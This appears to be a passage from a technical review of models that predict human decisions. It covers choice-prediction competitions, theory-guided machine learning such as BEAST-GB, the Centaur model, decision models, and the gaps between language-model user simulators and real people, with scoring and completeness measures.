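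In the 2015 competition, the baseline model, BEAST, had a mean squared error of 0.0099 and the winner had 0.0088, according to Bourgin and colleagues. In *DC44*, Cohen and Cohen describe an entry that extends BEAST without machine learning and has exactly the winning error. Standard learning programs that receive only the payoffs and probabilities have errors between 0.055 and 0.074 on the same test, which means their predictions are typically off by about 25 percentage points. No version of prospect theory reached the top ten. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016) describes a hybrid of theory and learning that came 14th, behind 13 variants of the baseline and ahead of all the learning programs without behavioural theory.

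The 2018 competition used 270 problems, with 694,500 decisions by 926 people, mostly Israeli students. Participants faced each of their problems 25 times. They got no feedback on the first five trials, but after each later one they saw what both options had paid. Teams trained their models on 210 problems and had to predict choice rates in the other 60, for each of five blocks of trials. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports each model's result as an equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people a researcher would have to observe in a problem before their average predicted the next person's choices better than the model does.

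The measure follows from the squared errors. Let V be the variance between people in a problem. The average of n people misses the next person by V + V/n, on average and in squared terms. The first part is there because people differ, and the second because the average of a small group is itself inexact. A model whose prediction misses the population's true choice rate by a squared error of D misses the next person by V + D. The two are equally good when

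n = V / D

For example, if V is 0.12 and D is 0.005, the model is as useful as data from 24 people. A designer can read this number as the size of the pilot study that the model replaces in each new situation.

The winning entry, a hybrid, scored 23.7. The best entry without machine learning, a model based heavily on BEAST, scored 22.7 and came second. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th of 20. With 60 test problems, chance could easily produce the gap between first and second place, and the same is true of 14 entries in all. The gap between the winner and the theory-free entry is statistically significant, but it depends on the skill of one team. The teams were free to use any approach and 19 of the 20 chose to use theory, which is better evidence of its value.

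### Theory as an input

The winning hybrid contained theory in two forms, both taken from Psychological Forest, a hybrid that the organisers had published as a second baseline. The first was a set of 13 features, numbers based on BEAST's mechanisms that describe a problem in psychological terms. One might measure, for example, how often one option would pay more than the other. The second was BEAST's own prediction, included as another feature. The winning team kept all these features and changed only the learning algorithm, to gradient boosting. Its input was the features together with the raw description of the gambles, 38 numbers altogether. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small decision trees, one after another, and fits each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones. A tree might correct, for instance, for BEAST's prediction being five points too high when the outcomes vary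 a lot and people have had no feedback.

Plonsky and colleagues call the psychological features "insights" and the finished prediction a "foresight". When they removed either and retrained the program, its predictions got worse. They then repeated the test with other theories, using only choices without feedback between gambles with known probabilities. Prospect theory addresses choices of this kind, so BEAST should have been at a disadvantage.

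| Theory | Equivalent number of observations, alone | As an input to a learning program |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Prospect theory with random error | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Prospect theory without random error | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.57 | 3.72 |

According to decision by sampling, people judge an amount by ranking it among others that come to mind. According to the priority heuristic, they compare gambles one feature at a time. The figures below 1 belong to models that predict either 0 or 100 per cent, and watching a single person would predict choices better than these models do. The comparison is not quite even, because BEAST's parameters came from a larger training set that included choices with feedback, but this is very unlikely to account for a factor of two.

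Every theory predicted choices better when its predictions were used as an input to a tree-based model than it did alone, and the least accurate theories improved most. Plonsky and colleagues explain that such a model can correct predictions that are wrong in a regular way, so a theory's predictions need to distinguish between different problems but don't need to be accurate. For example, a theory that always predicted the exact opposite of BEAST would have a large error but would be as useful an input as BEAST itself.

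The method starts with a model that predicts fairly well, breaks it into its parts, and gives a learning program both the parts and the model's prediction. Plonsky and colleagues tried it on two older datasets of people playing simple games in turns. The hybrid predicted better than the original model on both, and on one it also beat every entry in the competition that produced the data. In the 2018 competition, the winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so a designer could usually explain them by BEAST's mechanisms.

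Srivastava and Sifar (2022), in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, point out that the models in such contests went from explaining about 70 per cent of the variance in choices to more than 90 per cent, but they dispute that this precision can settle which model is right. Their objection matters less to a designer who only needs a forward model than to one who runs the model backwards to infer people's goals, because two models can predict the same choices and still imply different goals.

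### Training on theory first, then on people

Choosing features by hand takes expert knowledge, and there is usually more than one way to break a theory down. Bourgin and colleagues, several of whom were on the winning team of 2018, found a way to skip this step. A theory can make predictions for problems that nobody has ever faced, so they used BEAST to produce training data:

1. They generated about 100,000 new problems like those of 2015 and 85,000 like those of 2018.
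2. They ran BEAST on each problem and recorded its predicted choice rate.
3. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions from the payoffs and probabilities alone.
4. They continued training on the real human choices, with changes to the weights a thousand times smaller than before.

After step 3 the network is a copy of BEAST. Step 4 changes it only as much as needed to fit the human data. Bourgin and colleagues call the starting point a cognitive model prior.

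On the 2015 problems, this network's error was 0.0053, against 0.0070 for the best earlier hybrid and 0.074 for the same type of network without the prior. On the 2018 problems, its error was 0.0048, against 0.0057 for the winner. These scores deserve some caution, because the answers had been public for some time and Bourgin and colleagues searched about 20,000 network settings. They warn that researchers who keep returning to a published test set end up fitting their models to it.

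To remedy this, they ran a much larger test, paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to choose between gambles. The resulting dataset, choices13k, contains 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems, with about 16 people for each problem. To measure how the value of the prior changes as data accumulate, they held back a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks on growing shares of the rest.

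| Share of training data | Number of problems (approximate) | Reduction in error from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

When trained on about 100 problems, the network without the prior had an error of 0.039, and the network with it had an error of 0.016. With all the data, both reached about 0.0095. Much of that remaining error is probably noise, because each problem had only 16 participants. With 4 per cent of the data, about 400 problems, the network with the prior reached 0.0138. This was slightly better than any other kind of learning program achieved with the full training set. The best of those was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and had an error of 0.0141.

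This curve is perhaps the most useful one in the literature for a designer, since few companies will ever run 10,000 controlled choice problems about their own product. But it shows the prior under ideal conditions, because the problems in choices13k came from the same generated set on which the network had learned to copy BEAST, and BEAST was designed for this kind of gamble. Bourgin and colleagues leave open whether a weaker theory, such as expected utility, would also make a useful prior. Designers may have only a weaker theory to work with when they model choices about lane changes or search results.

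### Putting networks into the form of each theory

Peterson and colleagues used 9,831 of these problems to test classic theories of choice. An unconstrained network predicts well but gives little insight into why people choose as they do. A classic theory is easy to understand, but if it predicts badly, its general idea may be wrong or a theorist may have picked a poor curve. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept each theory's structure and used a network to find the best curve within it. They then removed the restrictions one by one.

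Here x denotes payoffs and p denotes probabilities. The most restricted version is expected utility, V(A) = Σ u(x)p, in which the network can learn any utility function u. The next is prospect theory, V(A) = Σ u(x)π(p), in which it can also learn any weighting function π. The third version allows any function of a single gamble, V(A) = f(x_A, p_A), so payoffs and probabilities can combine in any way, but the value of A cannot depend on gamble B. The last version removes that restriction. The probability of choosing A becomes g(x_A, p_A, x_B, p_B), where g is an ordinary network that receives all the information about both gambles.

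Expected utility with a learned utility curve needed only a quarter of the data, about 2,200 problems, to beat every utility function that theorists had proposed. The learned curve looked much like theirs, with diminishing returns and a difference between gains and losses. Prospect theory with learned curves needed a fifth of the data, about 1,800 problems, to beat all its published versions. It overweighted small probabilities much less than the classic experiments suggest. The 1992 version, which uses cumulative weights, predicted choices better than the simpler version with small amounts of data and slightly worse with large amounts. It may be popular partly because economists had tested it on small datasets.

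Letting payoffs and probabilities combine freely helped more than the step from expected utility to prospect theory had. Letting each gamble affect how people value the other helped most of all. Peterson and colleagues also report how often each model correctly predicted which gamble the majority would choose:

| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.4% |
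| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

By this measure, models based on almost 300 years of theory and models learned from the largest experiment on risky choice differ by about three percentage points. The differences in squared error matter far more for a system that needs probabilities than for one that only has to predict the more popular option.

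Peterson and colleagues proposed the mixture of theories themselves. They noticed that prospect theory did worst when one gamble was better than the other in every outcome, and when a likely loss was paired with a very uncertain option. The mixture has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that shows loss aversion. It also has two probability weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that inflates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the weight on each function. If one gamble is plainly better, the model instead predicts a fixed, learned rate of mistakes. The mixture performed as well as the unconstrained network on new problems and needed less data.

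BEAST outperformed all the other models when data were scarce but fell behind the unconstrained network as the data grew. None of 21 other published theories did better than prospect theory. The main results replicated with 1,000 new problems and new participants, although this test was also online and used the same format. Later work found that choices13k differs from laboratory data in ways that matter for testing.

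### BEAST-GB

Theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) returns to the hybrid that won in 2018, now called BEAST-GB (BEAST with gradient boosting). On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted more accurately than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models.

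This fits with Peterson and colleagues' finding that BEAST alone predicts less accurately than a network when data are plentiful. Plonsky and colleagues stress that theory can help even when it predicts poorly by itself, as one would expect from the trees in their program. If BEAST is wrong in a regular way, thousands of problems are enough for the trees to learn the correction, without using any of those data to relearn what BEAST already gets right.

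The more important result for a designer is that BEAST-GB predicted behaviour in experimental contexts it had not seen, and did so better than direct empirical generalization, which uses the choices people made in one experiment as the prediction for another. An engineer who applies last year's choice rates to a new product is doing much the same. However, all these contexts are choices between gambles, and generalizing from one such experiment to another is a much smaller step than generalizing from gambles to traffic.

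BEAST-GB also needs its options described in numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tests several ways to predict choices when the lotteries are described in words. In one, a language model extracts features modelled on BEAST's from the text, and a regression then uses them to predict the choice. Another approach is to train a language model directly on human choices. A model called Centaur was trained this way on more than ten million choices.

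### Choices that depend on what others will do

Another driver's behaviour may depend on what a person is thinking, whereas a gamble's probabilities don't. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) extended the method to choices that involve another person in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 2,416 games in which two players each choose between two moves, and collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people. Players had a new partner for each game and didn't learn the result of one game before playing the next.

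Take a game with these payoffs, where the first number in each cell goes to the player whose choice the model has to predict:

| | Other picks C | Other picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Player picks B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

The classical prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. C is never worse than D for the other player, so the first player should expect C and always choose B.

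Behavioural models let people think fewer steps ahead and make mistakes. A level-1 player treats the other as choosing at random. A is then worth 23.5 on average and B 24.5, and under a softmax rule with a sensitivity of 0.1 she picks B 52 per cent of the time. A level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1, which means a 66 per cent chance of C. B is now worth about 27.5 and A about 21.5, so she picks B 65 per cent of the time. (Zhu and colleagues also allow for a dislike of risk, which this example ignores.)

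Each model's completeness is measured on a scale where random guessing scores 0 per cent and an unconstrained network given only the payoffs scores 100 per cent. Nash equilibrium scored 22 per cent. Level-1 thinking with softmax errors and risk aversion scored 82 per cent, with the same parameters for every game. Small networks were then used to set the parameters separately for each game. Completeness rose to 96 per cent when everyone was kept at level 2 but the player's sensitivity, and her guess about the other player's sensitivity, could vary between games. It rose to 97 per cent when the number of thinking steps could vary as well.

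The player's own sensitivity mattered more than her beliefs about the other player. The usual softmax rule does not account for how hard a choice is to work out, but a designer could keep the rule and lower beta as situations get harder.

To find out what makes a game hard, Zhu and colleagues looked for features associated with low fitted sensitivity. These included the number of reasoning steps to an equilibrium, the awkwardness of the trade-offs between the two moves, the spread of the payoffs, and inequality between the players. They combined the features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with new participants. People took longer on more complex games and were less sure of their answers, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so most of the variation has other causes.

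*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the index and finds that people choose the move that theory prescribes less often as complexity rises, with a correlation of −0.44.

Every game was played for gains and had at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Since players never saw the results, the models describe how people behave towards a stranger they have just met. A robot that works beside the same person every day would also need a model of how that person learns.

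## Language models used to predict what people will do

BEAST-GB requires options described in numbers, but many of the choices designers care about involve text or images, such as a reply from a customer-service program or a web page with twenty links. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can take any situation described in words as input. Designers turn them into forward models in three ways.

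The simplest way to predict people's choices with a language model is to prompt a general-purpose model to play a person. The prompt describes the situation and often a persona, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio, and the model writes what this person would do. Each reply gives a single choice rather than a probability, so the designer usually has to ask many times and count the answers. Another way is to fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset, in this case records of human choices. The newest way is to use a decision model, a type of product that spread in 2026. It takes a description, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text.

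A decision model gives each option a probability, as a choice model does. However, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, note that developers fine-tune these models for jobs such as prioritising customer-support tickets. After such fine-tuning, a probability of 0.9 may mean that an option is very likely the right one, not that nine in ten people would choose it.

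### Centaur

The best-known fine-tuned model is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. Their training data, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments on topics such as gambling, memory and planning. They rewrote every experiment as text, with one document for each participant's whole session, from the instructions to the last choice.

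For each choice in a session, the model reads everything that came before and assigns a probability to each possible response. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the participant's actual response more probable. Errors in predicting the instructions don't affect the weights.

Adjusting all 70 billion weights would be expensive, so Binz and colleagues left them unchanged and added a few new ones. Each layer of the model multiplies its input X by a matrix W, and the fine-tuned version computes

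Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where α is a fixed number and only the narrow matrices L₁ and L₂ change during training. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers, while L₁ (8,000 by 8) and L₂ (8 by 8,000) hold 128,000 together. Over the whole model, the new weights add 0.15 per cent. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without fine-tuning 0.58, and a collection of specialised psychological theories 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the theories.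 Centaur beat the specialised theory in every experiment but one.

The comparison gives Centaur one advantage. Each theory used a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, so it can adjust its predictions for someone who is, say, unusually cautious. Theories with separate parameters for each person might have closed part of the gap.

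Three further tests used experiments outside Psych-101. One took a planning task from the training data and changed its story from spaceships to magic carpets. Another added a third option to a gambling task that had only two in the training data. The last used logic problems based on a law school admission test. For the first two tests, the theories used the parameters fitted to the most similar experiment in the training data.

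| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The middle row should interest designers most. Random guessing among three options scores 1.10, so after a small change to the task, the theory's parameters predicted choices about as poorly as guessing, while Centaur predicted them as well as before. All of these tests are still psychology experiments in text form, and most participants in Psych-101 come from rich Western countries.

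Centaur can also help a designer to build a simpler model. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but a positive rating from a more reliable expert. A weighted average of the two strategies, a formula that a designer can read, fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

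### Does Centaur model cognition or only behaviour?

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that it is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it contains no mechanisms that anyone can state in psychological terms. Serious theories of memory rule out some findings, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce even this pattern from suitable data, which makes its success weak evidence about how people think.

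Designers who only want accurate predictions still have reason to care about psychological mechanisms, because a mechanism implies limits that should hold in situations where nobody has collected data. Bowers (2025) reports a test of Centaur, which had predicted well how people perform when they repeat lists of digits. When Bowers and colleagues made the lists longer, Centaur showed no human-like limit and sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. Suppose a designer uses Centaur to decide whether a phone system can read out a 16-digit code only once. Centaur might predict that callers will type the code correctly, although any theory of short-term memory predicts that most will fail.

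However, the theory that failed when the gambling task gained a third option did have a mechanism. Neither a good average score nor a plausible mechanism guarantees that a model will work in a new setting, so a designer has to run transfer tests, preferably with extreme cases like Bowers's long lists.

The critics also question how much the fine-tuning adds. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) told five general-purpose language models how the spaceship planning task is structured. Without any training on human choices, the models reached a fit close to Centaur's. They call the comparison descriptive because they used only 300 human decisions and had to estimate each probability from 150 repeated answers. If the result holds up, a designer with a well-described task may get much of the benefit of fine-tuning from a better prompt.

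### Predicting the next choice and simulating a whole person

In most of these tests, Centaur received a real person's earlier choices and predicted only the next one. A user simulator, which stands in for the user while an assistant is trained or tested, has to produce the whole sequence itself.

Simulating a series of human choices is harder than predicting the next one. Suppose people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, settle on the better one and repeat their previous choice nine times in ten. A model that has learned only that people repeat themselves will predict their next choice very well. If it plays alone, it tends to stick with whichever machine it starts on and, in the long run, spends half its time on the worse one.

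Binz and colleagues let Centaur play two learning tasks on its own. In one, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on three tasks and confirmed that it predicts the next choice accurately, but found that the behaviour it generates diverges systematically from people's. *Toward an automated science of the mind* still describes data from models like Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human data. This dispute matters little for a planner that looks one step ahead and then observes the person again, but it matters a great deal for training an assistant over long conversations.

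### Models that act well but predict people badly

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) used 24 psychological tasks to test whether the model that is best at a task is also the best at predicting people who do it. The open models were four decision models (Laya, Intern-Decision, Nox and CLM), two small general-purpose models from the Llama and Qwen families, and Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur. The paper also tested Jev, a commercial decision model.

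In one task, people sort cards by colour, shape or number. They have to work out the current rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning.

| | Correct when acting alone | Negative log-likelihood on people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess among four options | 25.0% | 1.386 |
| Nox | 32.1% | 1.552 |
| Minitaur | 28.2% | 1.344 |
| Learning theory fitted to 300 other people | 48.9% | 0.840 |

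Nox acted best of the seven open models but predicted people's choices worse than a uniform guess. Overconfidence can cause this. If a model always gives 80 per cent to the option it rates most likely and splits the rest evenly among the other three, and people choose that option 40 per cent of the time, its log loss is 1.71, compared with 1.39 for a uniform guess. The model scores worse even though its top option is right more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance.

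None of the open models did the task well compared with people, who got half of their choices right. Nox's lead also depends on how Hou turned probabilities into actions. When every model took its most probable option, Minitaur came first at both acting and predicting. In a gambling task called Horizon, Nox was the best open model at both. So skill at a task is an unreliable guide to how well a model predicts people, though the same model can be best at both. On card sorting, the old-fashioned learning theory was far ahead of all seven open models, which suggests that a designer with data on the exact task should try a small theory first. Some language models can do the task, since Claude models that can reason before answering got about 65 per cent right on a small sample of the decisions.

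Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and on five of the nine prediction tasks it gave a probability of zero to something a person did. A planner using Jev would treat that action as impossible. Mixing in a small uniform probability for every option avoids this.

In Horizon, several models predicted choices almost as well as a theory fitted to people. But when participants had more choices ahead of them, they tried the less familiar option 10 percentage points more often, while the models predicted a change of between −0.5 and 2.6 points. The test had only six participants, but the error is serious for designers, who often need to know how behaviour will shift when the situation changes.

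### Too little variation

Saxena and colleagues compared ten decision models with eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. They classed four of the decision models (Jev, Mammoth, D1 Ultra and a model from Perplexity) as frontier models because of their scores on a general benchmark.

The first setting was a survey that asked American households what they would do if their income rose or fell by 10 per cent. Each model answered as 1,000 personas with the age, education, income bracket and other characteristics of real respondents. Saxena and colleagues compared the models' answers with the households' using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows quickly when a model never gives an answer that many people give. Spreading the answers evenly over all seven options scored 0.66, while the four frontier decision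 models scored between about 0.24 and 0.43. All but two of the language models did worse than the even spread, with scores from 1.2 to 2.5, because they gave the same few answers to almost everyone.

In the second setting, five classic economic games, the language models were better than the frontier decision models at giving answers that are common among people. The decision models came closer to the full range of human behaviour, but none matched it well. Perplexity's model and Mammoth did only slightly better than an even spread across the possible answers, and Jev did worse.

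The third setting was a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between two jobs with different wages and working arrangements. The share of applicants choosing the better-paid job rose gradually with the wage gap. The frontier decision models reproduced this curve, while the language models' predictions shifted almost all at once. An employer who used a language model to set wages would conclude that a few cents more could win over everybody. On average, the best decision model's curve was off by $1.14 an hour and the best language model's by $1.55.

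Before comparing the curves, Saxena and colleagues removed the effect of inattention, since between 25 and 30 per cent of the applicants seem to have chosen at random. Nearly all the models showed little or no inattention, so a designer who wants to predict what people will do has to add it to the models' predictions. If 90 per cent of attentive applicants would take a job and 28 per cent of all applicants choose at random, the share who accept will be 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.79.

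The models may also have seen these datasets during training, because all the data were already public. Decision models are clearly cheaper, however. Saxena and colleagues estimate that simulating 10,000 people over 50 periods would cost $3 to $9 with Perplexity's model and $400 to $600 with GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon.

Language models also vary less than people when predicting where people will click. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used twelve tests from design practice, in which 3,431 people saw a picture of a website, app or diagram and clicked where they would go first to complete a task. GPT-4.1 received the same pictures with a list of clickable elements. The element it chose most often matched people's most common choice in 71 per cent of the 45 tasks, but the distribution of its clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53 per cent. People clicked on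 an average of nine different elements per task, while the model clicked on about five.

The clicks that the model missed are often the reason for running such a test. People misread labels, confused similar terms or tried banners that were not links, and designers can learn from these mistakes what to fix. Adding randomness to the model's answers would not reproduce these mistakes, because the clicks would spread over elements that nobody uses as well as those that mislead people.

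Kuric and colleagues also gave the model profiles of individual participants, creating simple digital twins, or simulations of particular people. The profiles made the answers more believable but not meaningfully more accurate. All three researchers work at UXtweak, which runs a platform for tests with real participants, so they have a commercial interest in this result. But the tests came from real projects, and the researchers chose settings they expected to suit the model.

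### Too much cooperation and too much rationality

Simulated users are now common in tests of AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as changing a booking. In one of these tests, τ-bench, a language model plays an airline or shop customer and the agent handles its requests. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people. They used all 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and compared the people with 31 simulators.

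The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. Real customers wrote short messages 29 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o, which was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, whereas a person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return". When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while several simulators politely tried something else.

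Simulated customers make agents look better than they are. An agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. These rates are approximate because the automatic scoring often disagreed with the real customers, who considered 71 per cent of the conversations marked as failures to be successful.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity, covering the customers' behaviour, the agent's success and the ratings given afterwards, into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. In a small trial, telling GPT-5-mini about these differences in its prompt made it more like people in some respects but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

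The participants were also playing a role, since they were following instructions and had no flight of their own to change. A customer who has really missed a connection is probably even less patient, so the true gap may be larger.

Language models are also too cooperative outside customer service. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* reports that groups of language models are more cooperative and more alike than human groups. Ryan Liu and colleagues found that language models also overestimate how rational people are. A forward model with this fault would predict that most people will accept an even chance of winning 100 or losing 60, whereas prospect theory predicts that most will refuse. The error may be worse in more capable models, since Saxena and colleagues note that frontier language models often become "hyper-rational" on economic benchmarks.

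### Uneven accuracy across groups

A simulator may also represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had always failed with a simulated customer to tasks it had always completed. The average success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent by design.

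The calibration error in the table is the gap in percentage points between the success rate with real people and the simulated one, measured at each level and averaged across levels.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
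| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

In the first row, the agent's overall success rate with speakers of Standard American English almost exactly matched its rate with simulated customers, but only because the simulation's overestimates on some tasks cancelled out its underestimates on others. Across all American participants, the agent succeeded in 31 per cent of the tasks that it had always failed with simulated customers, and in only 39 per cent of those where the simulated rate was 60 per cent.

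Part of this gap is probably chance. Seshadri and colleagues set the difficulty levels from five runs per task, and an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail all five runs 33 per cent of the time. But this affects all groups alike, so it cannot explain the much larger error for speakers of African American Vernacular English. For those aged 55 and over, the agent's success rate was 33 per cent. The differences in success rate between countries were not statistically significant.

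A company that tested its agent only with simulated customers would not notice that the agent serves some real customers much worse than others. Training the agent with the same simulator could increase this inequality.

### Whether newer models do better

Many of these studies used models that were already old when the results appeared. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations about coding and writing. They took 5,000 real conversations on each subject and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals as the real users. A language model then described how each user behaved, such as how they asked for things, gave background and reacted. The researchers automatically sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour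 and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

On their measure of distance, two sets of real users were 0.03 apart for coding and 0.02 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, was 0.25 from real users for coding and 0.47 for writing. Every simulator showed a gap, but combining two that behaved differently produced a mixture closer to real users than either alone.

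| Study | Models that played or predicted people | Did newer or larger models do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 31, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.1 | Reliably only in the GPT series |
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking | Unknown, as they compared only GPT-4o with people |
| Mehri and colleagues | 24, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Larger models did in two families, with no steady trend in two others |
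| Kuric and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 | No meaningful improvement, even with reasoning |
| Saxena and colleagues | Ten decision models and eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol | Among decision models, those with higher benchmark scores usually did |

One possible reason for the weak trend is that developers train chatbots to be helpful and consistent, which customers often are not. In a preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues, a small Qwen model behaved more like real users before this training than after it.

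Fine-tuning on human conversations might undo the effect, but the evidence is mixed. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to simulate users, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding conversations. On the customer-service tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave the same model an index of 46.9, far below GPT-4o's 71.2. They attribute the poor results of such specialised models to trouble following the instructions for a complicated role. The driving experiments by Jiang and colleagues also give reason to doubt that a more realistic simulator would train a better assistant.

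## Testing whether a choice model is accurate enough to use

Before using a forward model in an AI system, a designer needs to know how large the model's errors are and whether they will grow once the system interacts with real people. Tests on held-out data provide only part of this information.

### Scoring predictions

Researchers usually score predicted choice rates by squared error, and predictions of single choices by negative log-likelihood, as in the tests of Centaur. Both scores are lowest on average when the model predicts the true probabilities. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) show in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* that a model's average excess over this minimum is the squared distance from the true value for squared error, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution for negative log-likelihood.

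Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers let a merging car in, and one model predicts 41 per cent while another predicts 99 per cent. Both are off by 29 percentage points, so they have the same squared error of 0.084. But the negative log-likelihood is 0.17 above its minimum for the first model and 0.78 above it for the second. A planner using the second model would barely allow for the three drivers in ten who don't give way, so negative log-likelihood is usually the better score for a model used in a machine that can hurt someone.

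A model is calibrated if the choices it predicts with 70 per cent probability occur 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, a researcher sorts the predictions into bands by probability and compares the average prediction in each band with how often the choice occurred. Planners need calibrated probabilities because they multiply them by payoffs. But calibration alone is not enough. If 60 per cent of drivers brake, a model that always predicts a 60 per cent chance of braking is calibrated, but it gives the same prediction for a driver who is slowing down as for one who is speeding up.

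### How much of the error a better model could remove

People who face the same situation choose differently, so even the best possible prediction has some error. This irreducible error sets the noise ceiling. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that an accuracy of 55 per cent would be striking for the direction of a share price and very poor for the movement of a planet. They therefore measure a model's completeness:

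completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − irreducible error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing. (Zhu and colleagues' percentages for two-player games are a version of this measure, with a neural network in place of the ceiling.)

Suppose 70 per cent of people choose A over B. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, a guess of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 for every person. The best prediction, 0.7, has an average error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A model that predicts 0.6 has an average error of 0.22. That is only 12 per cent lower than the error from guessing 0.5, but the largest possible reduction is 0.04 and the model achieves 0.03 of it, so it is 75 per cent complete.

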